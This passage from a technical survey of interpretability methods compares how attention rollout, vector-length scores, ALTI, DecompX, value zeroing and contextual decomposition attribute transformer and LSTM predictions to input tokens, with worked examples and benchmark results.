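Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, although the agreement experiment would suggest the opposite. Flow on attention weights alone beat raw attention on four of the five, by modest amounts. Flow with gradients was the best of these five methods on every dataset, but two other gradient- and relevance-based methods beat it on Yelp, and its lead over integrated gradients on Amazon and AG News was only 0.005. These results give some support to Bastings and Filippova, since integrated gradients need no attention graph. Attention-based scores improve mainly when they use gradient information, and even then they are often only slightly better than a plain gradient method.

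The more recent *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) introduces FlowTracer, which supports reinforcement learning for models that write out their reasoning. The reward depends on the final answer, so the training method has to decide which earlier tokens deserve credit for it. FlowTracer extracts a set of multi-step, flow-conserving paths to the answer from the attention graph and uses them to assign the credit. The paper claims only that these paths are a better guide than raw attention weights, not that attention fully explains the reasoning. The narrower claim is easier to test because a training signal can be useful without faithfully describing the computation. FlowTracer needs an answer with a definite position in the output, so it cannot yet handle open-ended writing or sequences of tool calls, and its attention graphs may become noisier in contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

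## Adding value vectors, residual connections and normalisation to attention scores

Ignoring the value vectors, as rollout and flow do, can reverse the ranking of two tokens by how much they contribute. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the separator token that BERT places between passages, and 0.2 to "keys". If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2 respectively, the separator adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the output, and "keys" adds one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is five times as long.

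### The length of what attention adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a context-mixing score. For one head, the score of token j at position i is

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here α is the attention weight and the bars denote length. The function f computes the value vector and then applies the head's output matrix, which maps that vector back to the model's full width.

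BERT's separator tokens behave much like attention sinks, in that they receive very large attention weights but changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. On 992 Wikipedia extracts, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector, so its short vectors largely offset its large weights. The correlation for ordinary tokens was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), although their attention weights were barely related to frequency.

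### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

The 2020 score covers only attention. A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended it to the first half of a BERT layer, in three steps:

1. For each token j, add up the vectors αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) from all heads. Adding them before measuring the length lets opposing heads cancel.
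2. Add the residual vector xᵢ to position i's own term.
3. Pass each term v through the normalisation separately, as g(v) = γ ⊙ (v − mean(v)) / s, where γ is a learned scale for each dimension and s is the standard deviation of the complete vector.

The third step works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and because every term uses the same s. The resulting vectors, written Tᵢ(xⱼ), add up exactly to the output of this half of the layer, apart from a constant bias. The length of each vector is its score. However, the decomposition does not predict what the model would do without token j, because removing the token would also change the attention weights and s.

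To summarise how much a layer mixes, they compare the length of everything that arrives from other positions with the length of what the position keeps:

rᵢ = ‖Σ_{j≠i} Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖ + ‖Tᵢ(xᵢ)‖)

If the context adds a vector of length 1 and the position keeps one of length 4, the ratio is 20%. The average in two encoders depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
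|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's fixed residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, without the residual | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally is therefore far off for these models. Attention's output vectors are short compared with the residual vectors, partly because the value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors in the larger models and partly because heads give so much weight to tokens with short vectors.

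### Does BERT mostly preserve its tokens?

Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers preserve each position's vector much more than they mix it with others. They suggested that this explains why other researchers could remove or flatten many attention patterns with little loss of performance. The finding also fits BERT's training, in which most input tokens are unmasked and already correct, so BERT only has to reproduce them. BERT does need context for masked tokens, and their mixing ratio was higher in the middle and later layers (19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall). A decoder has to predict a different word at every position, so there is little reason to assume that its ratio matches BERT's.

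Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues objected in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the residual connection carries more than the original token. When the vector at "keys" reaches the sixth layer, five layers have already added context to it, and the ratio counts all of that context as preserved.

Rough arithmetic supports the objection. If the 18.8% were a true share and each of BERT's twelve layers replaced that much of the vector, only about 8% (0.812¹²) of it would have stayed at its own position throughout. But the objection doesn't refute the finding about single layers, because small contributions from each layer can add up to a large total.

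The ratio shows that, in one attention block, the newly mixed-in part is usually much shorter than the part carried forward. It cannot show where the carried part originally came from. It also cannot show that the new part is unimportant, because a short vector that encodes "plural" may determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are". The suggested explanation for removable attention patterns is therefore plausible but unproven.

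Mohebbi and colleagues' measure, value zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and records how much another token's output changes. It leaves the residual connection in place, so it can rank the context tokens by their effect on a layer's output. But their experiments normalise the scores to add up to 1, so a layer that barely mixes information between tokens could have the same scores as one that mixes heavily.

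If each layer's scores are accurate, rollout largely avoids the problem with the residual, because it traces the context in the residual back to the tokens it came from.

### GlobEnc and ALTI

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) is one of two methods from that year that combine vector-based scores with rollout. It keeps vector length as the measure and adds the layer's second residual connection and second normalisation. It leaves out the feed-forward network's output because the network's nonlinear function cannot be split into a sum over tokens. The network still affects the scores slightly through the standard deviation used in the second normalisation. Because the scores already include the actual residual connections, GlobEnc multiplies them across layers without rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual.

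Modarressi and colleagues compared several versions of rollout with gradient times input on BERT fine-tuned for film-review sentiment. Ordinary rollout had a rank correlation of −0.24. Replacing its fixed residual with a measured one raised this to 0.19, which supports Kobayashi and colleagues' finding about the size of the residual. Using vector lengths with the actual residual raised it to 0.73. Adding only the first normalisation lowered the correlation to −0.21, while adding both gave 0.77. The two normalisations have extreme scaling weights in opposite directions, and Modarressi and colleagues suspect that they partly cancel. The 18.8% mixing ratio includes only the first normalisation, so it may be somewhat distorted, but the 22.3% ratio calculated without it leads to the same conclusion.

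Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argued that length is the wrong measure because it ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, was developed in Barcelona and starts from the same vectors as the 2021 score. It measures how close each vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) lies to their sum yᵢ:

cᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

The subscript 1 means Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values. A few dimensions with extreme values influence it less than they influence ordinary (Euclidean) length. The scores for each position are scaled to add up to 1, and rollout combines them across layers.

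Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), which add up to (4, 1). The sum has a Manhattan length of 5, and the three vectors are at Manhattan distances of 2, 4 and 6 from it. ALTI subtracts each distance from 5 and replaces negative results with 0, which gives 3, 1 and 0, or 75%, 25% and 0% after scaling. The vectors' Euclidean lengths would give 48%, 36% and 16%.

The third token's vector opposes the result, and ALTI gives it a score of zero, even though removing the vector would move the output by a distance of 1, which is the vector's length. An ALTI score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a token had no effect. ALTI measures how closely a vector resembles the result, whereas length measures how far the output would move if that vector were removed and everything else stayed fixed.

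In practice, resemblance worked better. On the same film-review task, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average fall in the predicted probability, a test called comprehensiveness. ALTI scored 0.317, integrated gradients 0.223, GlobEnc 0.174 and rollout 0.074. Replacing the 2021 lengths with ordinary distance to the output raised ALTI's score from 0.134 to 0.300, and Manhattan distance raised it to 0.317. GlobEnc scored lower than integrated gradients on this test, even though it agreed strongly with gradients.

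ALTI leaves out the entire second half of the layer. Adding the second normalisation made a negligible difference to ALTI, although GlobEnc had depended on that step. Perhaps Manhattan distance, which ALTI uses, is less sensitive to the extreme dimensions that the second normalisation corrects. Both methods also leave out the classifier on top of the model, so, like rollout, they can't distinguish between possible answers.

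### Carrying the decomposition to the output

Rollout uses a single number for each pair of tokens, so GlobEnc and ALTI reduce every vector to a number before combining the layers. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the vectors. At every position, it stores one vector per input token, and these vectors sum to the position's full vector. Each layer then transforms them separately, using the attention weights and normalisation standard deviations from the original run.

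The difficult part is the feed-forward network's nonlinear function, which DecompX replaces with a straight line through zero whose slope is the function's output divided by its input. For example, if the function returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, and token A contributes 5 and token B contributes −3, then the input and output are both 2. The slope is 1, so A gets 5 and B gets −3. If A contributes 2 instead, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so the slope is 0 and both tokens get 0, even though the output would have been 2 without B. The tokens' shares always add up to the function's output, but the method can miss the influence of a token that switches a feature off.

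DecompX also divides the bias terms among the tokens and passes the vectors through the classifier. Its final scores add up to the logit of a chosen class and can be negative. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-scored tokens in the film-review sentences, the average fall in probability was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. Leaving the feed-forward network out of DecompX reduced its figure to 0.494, and leaving out the classifier reduced it to 0.288, below ALTI, so much of its advantage on this task comes from explaining a particular answer.

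*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method for decoders. A decoder's final vector is the sum of the starting embedding and everything the layers added to it, so its logit for a word is also a sum. ALTI-Logit first calculates how much each position adds to the logit through attention in each layer. It then uses ALTI with rollout to divide that amount among the input tokens. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

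Subtracting the scores for "have" from those for "has" gives a contrastive attribution, which explains why the model preferred one to the other. ALTI-Logit also calculates what each feed-forward network adds to the logit, but it doesn't divide that amount among the tokens.

| Method | Parts included | Parts left out | How it joins layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 lengths | Attention weights, value and output matrices | Residuals, normalisation, feed-forward network | It does not |
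| 2021 lengths | The same, plus first residual and normalisation | Feed-forward network, second residual and normalisation | It does not |
| GlobEnc | Attention, both residuals and normalisations | Feed-forward output, classifier | Rollout |
| ALTI | Same as 2021 lengths | Second half of the layer, classifier | Rollout |
| DecompX | Whole layer (feed-forward network approximated), classifier | Tokens' effects on attention weights | Carries vectors forward |
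| ALTI-Logit | Attention, residuals, normalisation, output logit | Token shares of the feed-forward contribution | Rollout, then a sum of logit changes |

All six methods treat the attention weights as given, so they do not measure a token's influence in directing attention towards another word.

### Newer decoders

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama 3.2 and tested it on subject-verb agreement. The paper compared it with AttnLRP, which passes the logit backwards through the network and also assigns credit to the queries and keys that set the attention weights. The main measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the verb's subject, so it equals 1 if the subject always ranks first.

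On the small GPT-2, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 and AttnLRP 0.63. The order reversed on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, where ALTI-Logit scored 0.62 and AttnLRP 0.81, and the 3-billion-parameter version gave a similar result. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In the examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to Llama's beginning-of-text token, which can push the subject into second place. This doesn't fully explain the reversal, because ALTI-Logit ranked the subject among the top two tokens in only 69% of cases, against 88% for AttnLRP. The test also measures how plausible the scores look, since the model may not have relied on the subject. The original ALTI-Logit benchmark also marked the first subject in the sentence as correct even when the verb belonged to another, which lowered ALTI-Logit's score on the small GPT-2 to about 0.60.

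Other papers borrow parts of these methods. *LaTIM* (2025) adapts the vector-length scores, ALTI and ALTI-Logit to Mamba, a type of language model without attention weights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) approximates a decoder's logit by combining token weights from attention with gradients, but discards negative contributions.

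*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries token vectors through the whole network, as DecompX does, in Llama and Qwen2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. It divides each feed-forward neuron's output among the tokens with a softmax, so a token that contributes nothing to the neuron's input still receives a share. If token A contributes 2 and token B contributes 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, and B receives 12% of the output. Hong and colleagues call the method faithful partly because its parts add up to the model's actual vectors, but any division whose shares total 100% has that property.

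Their intervention experiment is better evidence. They gave models false information before a factual question and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in the hidden states. They then masked the input tokens that, according to DePass, contributed most to the untruthfulness signal. On one set of factual prompts, the false information cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 72% to 10%, and the masking raised it to 56%. An earlier method, which masks tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful, raised it to only 33%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models.

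## Value zeroing

Value zeroing removes one token's contribution inside a layer, runs the whole layer again and measures how much the output changes. For example, to measure how much "keys" contributes to the vector at "cabinet" in the sixth layer, one sets the value vector of "keys" to zero in that layer and compares the new vector at "cabinet" with the original. Because the whole layer runs again, the measurement includes the feed-forward network, which most of the vector-based scores leave out because its nonlinear function makes its output hard to divide among tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the 2023 paper that defined context mixing, introduced the method.

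### The score

Let yᵢ be a layer's normal output at position i, and let yᵢ(j→0) be its output when token j's value vector is zero in every head. The score of token j at position i is the cosine distance between the two:

score = 1 − (yᵢ · yᵢ(j→0)) / (‖yᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ(j→0)‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A notebook for a 2025 tutorial, Mohebbi's *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, contains code for the procedure:

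1. Run the model once on the full input and save what enters and leaves each layer.
2. Feed a layer its saved input again, with token j's values set to zero. The queries and keys do not change, so neither do the attention weights.
3. Let the layer finish, including the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward network, and compare its output at each position with the saved output.
4. Repeat for every token and every layer, then scale the scores at each position so that they add up to 1.

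Each layer starts from its own saved input, so a change made in one layer never reaches the next. The scores therefore measure context mixing within individual layers. In a decoder, zeroing token j can affect only position j and later ones, because earlier positions cannot attend to it.

Value zeroing also scores each token's effect on itself. The residual connection still carries the token's earlier vector forward when its value vector is set to zero, so this score measures only what the token adds to itself through attention.

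Mohebbi's blog post *value zeroing* gives an example from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The input is "Either you win the game or you ... the game", with a masked word in the gap. In the first two layers, tokens mix mainly with their neighbours, and "either" exchanges information with "or". In layers 4 to 7, matching words in the two halves mix, such as "game" with "game" and "win" with the masked word. In layers 9 to 11, many positions draw on "win" and "or". In the last layer, each token's highest score is for itself. A single row of attribution scores could not show these changes across layers, although this is only one example sentence.

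### An example with one head

Take a layer with one head and no normalisation or feed-forward network. The residual connection delivers the vector (1, 0) to token i. Token j has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value of (0.1, 0), token k has a weight of 0.2 and a value of (0, 2), and token i's own value is zero. The output is

(1, 0) + 0.7 × (0.1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (1.07, 0.4)

Zeroing j's value changes the output to (1, 0.4), which points in almost the same direction as before. Zeroing k's value changes the output to (1.07, 0), which rotates it by about 20 degrees.

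| Token | Attention weight | Length of the vector it adds | Cosine distance when zeroed | Share after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |
| k | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.063 | 99.6% |

Value zeroing and vector length both rank k first, whereas attention ranks j first. k's vector is less than six times as long as j's, but its value-zeroing score is more than 200 times as high. This is because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. Zeroing k rotates the output through an angle about 16 times as large as zeroing j does, and 16 squared is 256. The squaring does not change the order of the tokens, but it means that the scaled scores do not measure shares of the information that a token received.

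Cosine distance also does not measure changes in length. Suppose that k's value is zero as well, so the output is (1.07, 0). Zeroing j's value shortens the output to (1, 0), and j scores 0 because the direction has not changed. If j's value were (10, 0), zeroing it would shorten the output from (8, 0) to (1, 0), and j would still score 0.

This probably matters little in BERT, where normalisation at the end of each layer gives the output vectors similar lengths. Most current decoders normalise before each part of the layer instead, so the lengths can vary widely. What later layers add also has a smaller relative effect on a longer vector. Inseq, an open-source attribution toolkit, implements value zeroing with cosine distance by default but also offers Euclidean distance, which would give 0.07 and 7 in the two cases above.

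### Holding attention fixed

Zeroing only the value keeps the attention weights of the original run, which blanking the whole token would shift.

Mohebbi's post *value zeroing* uses a case from Madsen (2021) to show how masking a word can hide its importance. A sentiment classifier is given "The movie is great. I really liked it." and attends mostly to "great". Masking "great" leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged, which suggests that the word did not matter. According to the post, attention has shifted to "liked", which makes up for the missing word. Holding the attention weights fixed prevents this, because "liked" keeps the small weight it had in the original run.

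That is a good reason to fix the attention weights to describe what happened in the original run. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier needed the word "great" should let the model recompute them, and the correct answer is then no. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* separates these questions by testing attribution scores both with attention weights saved from the original input and with weights the model recomputes.

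Fixing attention does not fully solve the problem of redundancy. Value zeroing removes one token at a time, as blank-out does, so it also understates the influence of tokens that have the same effect. Suppose the residual is (1, 0) and two tokens each add (0, 1), so the output is (1, 2). Zeroing either token gives (1, 1), at a distance of 0.05 from the original output. Zeroing both gives (1, 0), at a distance of 0.55, which is more than five times the sum of the separate scores.

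A more serious limitation is that value zeroing misses the influence a token has by taking attention away from other tokens. In the table's example, removing j before the softmax makes the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1. Attention knockout, an intervention used in circuit analysis, removes tokens this way. The weight of k rises from 0.2 to 0.67, and the output moves from (1.07, 0.4) to (1, 1.33), a distance of 0.16. Removing k in the same way gives a distance of 0.06. Token j now ranks first, although value zeroing gave it a score near zero.

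Attention sinks in large decoders resemble token j. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that appears to detect apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. In this head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest. Value zeroing would correctly show that the marker contributes very little content. However, removing the marker from the input made Gemma's attention patterns much smoother, spreading the weight over other tokens. The marker limits mixing between tokens by absorbing attention, and a score that holds attention fixed cannot measure this effect.

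### Three tests on BERT

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests the method on sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In each sentence, a cue word determines the correct form of a masked target word. For example, "keys" determines whether a masked verb should be "are" or "is". The tests use pre-trained BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task.

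The first test checks how much of the target's score goes to the cue. Value zeroing identified the cues better than the rival methods. This is a test of plausibility, since it assumes that BERT uses the word that grammatically determines the target's form. It can still help rule out bad methods, because if a model reliably gets agreement right but a method never scores the cue above other words, the method is probably missing some of the cue's influence.

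The second test replaces that assumption with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden vectors. If the target takes in the cue's number in a certain layer, the number should be easier for a probe to read from the target's vector there. According to Mohebbi's post *value zeroing*, the method's results agreed with probing better than those of earlier methods did.

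Gradients calculated separately for each layer should do badly on a test like this. After the last layer, BERT's prediction for a masked word depends only on the vector at the masked position, so the gradient at every other position is zero. In the early layers, the prediction still depends on information held at the cue's position, and the gradient there can be large. As this information moves to the target position, the gradient at the cue falls and the probe's performance improves. The gradient thus reflects how much the prediction still depends on the cue's position, which is close to the opposite of how much information has already moved. This is a good reason not to measure context mixing with layer-wise gradients, but it doesn't apply to gradients at the input embeddings, which attribution methods normally use.

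Value zeroing's agreement with the probe should be treated with some caution. BERT has only about a dozen layers, so a comparison across them has only about a dozen data points. The probe also measures everything the target's vector has accumulated so far, whereas value zeroing measures what one layer mixes in. If a single middle layer transferred the cue's number to the target and the residual connection then preserved it, the probe would do well in every later layer, but the cue's value zeroing score would fall again after that middle layer. It would be fairer to compare the scores with the probe's improvement from one layer to the next.

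The third test measures faithfulness to the model's output by combining value-zeroing scores across layers with rollout and comparing the result with blank-out scores. Mohebbi reports that value zeroing again did better than earlier methods. This comparison alone does not show that the scores are accurate, because the best of several methods can still rank many words in the wrong order.

When value zeroing and blank-out disagree, it isn't clear which is wrong. Blank-out lets attention shift and measures the probability of an answer, while value zeroing does neither. The argument for fixed attention also implies that blank-out can underrate a word like "great", so it is an imperfect standard for judging value zeroing. But an attribution score is supposed to explain the prediction, and only the third of the three tests involves the prediction.

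### Homophones in speech models

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, applied value zeroing to a case where the model has very little choice about which word to use. The French words "livre" and "livres" (book and books) sound the same, so a model that transcribes speech has to get the grammatical number from a cue word, such as the article "les". They collected 1,000 recordings that all their models transcribed correctly, and zeroed the values of all the audio frames belonging to a word, about 19 on average. In XLSR-53, an encoder-only model, the cue contributed most to the ambiguous word in layers 10, 12 and 15, and a probe for number improved sharply around layer 10. In Whisper, which also has a decoder, the cue contributed little in the encoder but a lot in the decoder, which has access to the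 "les" already written. To check this, they silenced the cue in the audio, which greatly reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the correct word but barely affected Whisper's. Blanking the written cue in Whisper's decoder did reduce its confidence. This supports value zeroing better than the BLiMP results do, because a separate experiment confirmed what the scores suggested about where each type of model gets the number. However, the experiment only confirms the broad difference between the two designs, not the scores for individual layers.

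### Zero as a baseline

Setting a value to zero can produce unfamiliar inputs, as any other baseline can. Mohebbi argues in the notebook that zeroing only the value avoids this problem, because the token keeps its identity within the layer. The attention weights do stay the same, but the feed-forward network receives a sum with one term missing, and it may never have received such a sum in training.

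Zero may also be a poor baseline for "no information". In BERT and GPT-2, each value vector includes a learned bias that is the same for every token. Suppose the bias in one head is (0, 1). Because the attention weights add up to 1, the bias adds (0, 1) to that head's weighted sum whichever tokens the head attends to, so it carries no information about them. But zeroing the value vector of a token with a weight of 0.7 also removes 0.7 of the bias. Part of the token's score then reflects only its attention weight, which value zeroing was meant to improve on. Using the average value vector as the baseline would reduce this effect, though the average is no more natural than zero as the value of a particular word.

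A token's value vector can also be replaced with one that the model computed on a different text. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used this method alongside ordinary value zeroing. They took short Wikipedia biographies with two to six cues to a person's gender, such as "actor" or "she", and had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun. They swapped every cue for its opposite-gender equivalent, ran the model on the altered text and saved its value vectors. They then ran the original text with one token's value vector in one layer replaced by the saved one, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Unlike in value zeroing, the change passes through the remaining layers to the prediction.

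The two methods gave mostly similar results. BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Replacing the names at the start of each biography with "he" or "she" did not change the value-zeroing pattern, so the cue's position seems to matter more than whether it is a name. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

The one exception was texts with only two cues, the person's first and last names. There, substituting the first name's value affected GPT-2's prediction more than substituting the last name's, although value zeroing generally shows GPT-2 drawing more on later cues. Amirzadeh and colleagues note that a surname doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. A model can therefore mix a word heavily into its representations without using it for the answer, and value zeroing cannot detect the difference.

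The experiments showing that GPT-2 relies on the last cue identify the position from which gender information reaches the pronoun, but that information may have come from several words. GPT-2 could attend to the earlier cues when it processed the last one, so by the upper layers the vector there also contains information from them. Zeroing or replacing the value at that position therefore removes or reverses some of their information too.

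### Scores for a whole model

Value zeroing combines its scores from each layer using rollout to get one score per input token. It therefore relies on rollout's assumption that influence multiplies along a path and adds up across paths. The squaring in cosine distance makes this assumption harder to defend, because the multiplied scores are not proportions of a quantity that flows through the layers.

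The scaled scores also leave out the residual connection. In the one-head example, they are 99.6% for k, 0.4% for j and 0% for token i, because i's value is zero. If rollout multiplies these scores without adding a residual, it ignores everything that i carried into the layer, even though that contributed (1, 0) of the final (1.07, 0.4). Adding rollout's fixed residual gives i half of the credit and k nearly all of the rest. But Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest that half is far too little for the residual in BERT. It would be better to measure the residual's share separately in each layer.

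Like rollout scores, value zeroing scores are not tied to a particular answer, even when they are chained. Value zeroing as originally defined measures the change in a layer's output vector, and Inseq's code computes the scores without using the predicted token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* misreads this definition when it suggests that value zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests that track probability because it directly measures the causal effect of zeroing on the prediction.

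The same paper is one of the few to try the method on large decoders. It uses Inseq to apply value zeroing to Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, where the method had no consistent advantage over gradient methods. Value zeroing was also by far the slowest method, taking an average of 45.2 seconds for one film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 0.31 seconds for raw attention.

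The time value zeroing takes grows quickly with the length of the text because the procedure reruns every layer once per token. A text of 1,000 tokens needs the equivalent of 1,000 extra runs of the model, and each run takes longer than it would on a shorter text. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the computation by at least four, and by nearly eight once attention accounts for most of the computation in each run.

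Some of this work is avoidable. With attention fixed, zeroing token j just subtracts j's weighted value from what reaches position i, so only position i has to go through the rest of the layer again. For a single position, such as the last one in a decoder, scoring all tokens then takes roughly as much computation as one extra run of the model. This saving doesn't apply to rollout, which needs the scores at every position in the lower layers.

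## Contextual decomposition of recurrent language models

Contextual decomposition splits each of a network's internal states into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else, then carries both parts forward to the prediction. DecompX does something similar in transformers. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced the method for LSTMs. The Amsterdam group used its generalised version to argue that an LSTM defaults to singular and masculine, and predicts plural or feminine only when there is evidence for them.

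### How an LSTM updates its state

As it reads a sentence, an LSTM keeps a cell state c, which works as its memory, and a hidden state h, from which it predicts the next word. At step t it combines the embedding xₜ of the current word with the previous hidden state:

f = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

i = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

c̃ = tanh(W_c xₜ + V_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)

o = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

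cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ c̃

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

W and V are learned matrices, and each b is a learned intercept that doesn't depend on the input. The sigmoid σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate c̃ is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes to h. A final matrix D and a decoder intercept b_d turn h into logits.

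To predict "greet" after "The boys near the car", the network has to keep in memory that "boys" is plural while it reads three more words.

### Dividing the state between the phrase and the rest

For a chosen phrase, the method writes both states as sums:

cₜ = βᶜ + γᶜ and hₜ = β + γ

where β comes from the phrase and γ from everything else. The logits are then Dβ + Dγ + b_d, and Dβ contains the phrase's score for every word in the vocabulary. Scoring a phrase takes one forward pass and no backward pass.

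The sums inside the gates are easy to divide, but the curved functions around them are not, because tanh(y₁ + y₂) is not tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂). Murdoch and colleagues therefore divide each function's output among its inputs by averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be added, as the Shapley value does. With two inputs, the share of y₁ is

L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

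Suppose the phrase contributes 2 to the input of tanh and the intercept contributes 1, so the output is tanh(3) = 0.995. If the phrase comes first, it adds 0.964 and the intercept adds 0.031. If the intercept comes first, it adds 0.762 and the phrase adds 0.233. Averaging over the two orders gives the phrase 0.60 and the intercept 0.40.

A gate never has more than four inputs, so the average takes little computation. But Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they allowed only the orders in which the intercept comes first, which would give the phrase 0.233 in this example. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) objected that this inflates the intercept's share and makes it independent of the size of the other inputs, so they average over all orders.

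### Fifteen products

Once every gate is a sum of shares, the products in the equation for cₜ can be multiplied out. The forget gate has three shares (phrase, outside words and intercept) and the old cell state has two, which gives six products. The input gate and the candidate have three shares each, which gives nine more. In every product, one factor acts as a gate and the other is the source, the content that the gate lets through.

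| Gate share × source share | Products | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | 2 | β | β |
| Phrase × intercept | 1 | β | β |
| Intercept × phrase | 2 | β | β |
| Outside × phrase | 2 | γ | β |
| Intercept × intercept | 1 | γ | β while reading the phrase, otherwise γ |
| Phrase × outside | 2 | γ | γ |
| Outside × outside | 2 | γ | γ |
| Outside × intercept | 1 | γ | γ |
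| Intercept × outside | 2 | γ | γ |

The 2018 version assigns five products to the phrase and excludes anything that outside words contributed to. This strict rule causes problems for long-distance agreement. Suppose the forget gate for one memory unit is 0.9 while the network reads "near the car", with 0.1 of this coming from the phrase "the boys", 0.3 from the intercept and 0.5 from outside words. If the unit starts with a value of 1 from "the boys", it still holds 0.9³ = 0.73 of that value after three words. The 2018 version credits the phrase with only 0.4³ = 0.06, because it counts only what the phrase and the intercept contribute to the gate.

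Jumelet and colleagues similarly argue that the subject determines a verb's form, while the words in between determine when the model should use that information. They therefore attribute a product to the phrase if the source came from the phrase, even when the gate came from words outside it.

The reverse case stays in γ. If "car" makes the network forget "boys", the product has "car" in the gate and "boys" in the source, so the method doesn't attribute the loss to "car". Value zeroing similarly misses the effect of tokens that act by drawing attention away from others.

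Murdoch and colleagues did not divide the output gate, because doing so did not improve their results, but Jumelet and colleagues divided it like the other gates.

The larger change in the 2019 version is that researchers can choose which products to include. To isolate the intercepts, Jumelet and colleagues start β with the network's initial state, treat the intercepts as the phrase and put every word in γ. To measure what a phrase contributes without the intercepts, they drop every product that contains one. Even when the intercepts are isolated, their contribution still depends partly on the sentence, because the words control the gates it passes through.

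### Tests on sentiment and arithmetic

Murdoch and colleagues tested their version on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", their method gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the four other methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score. They then collected film reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

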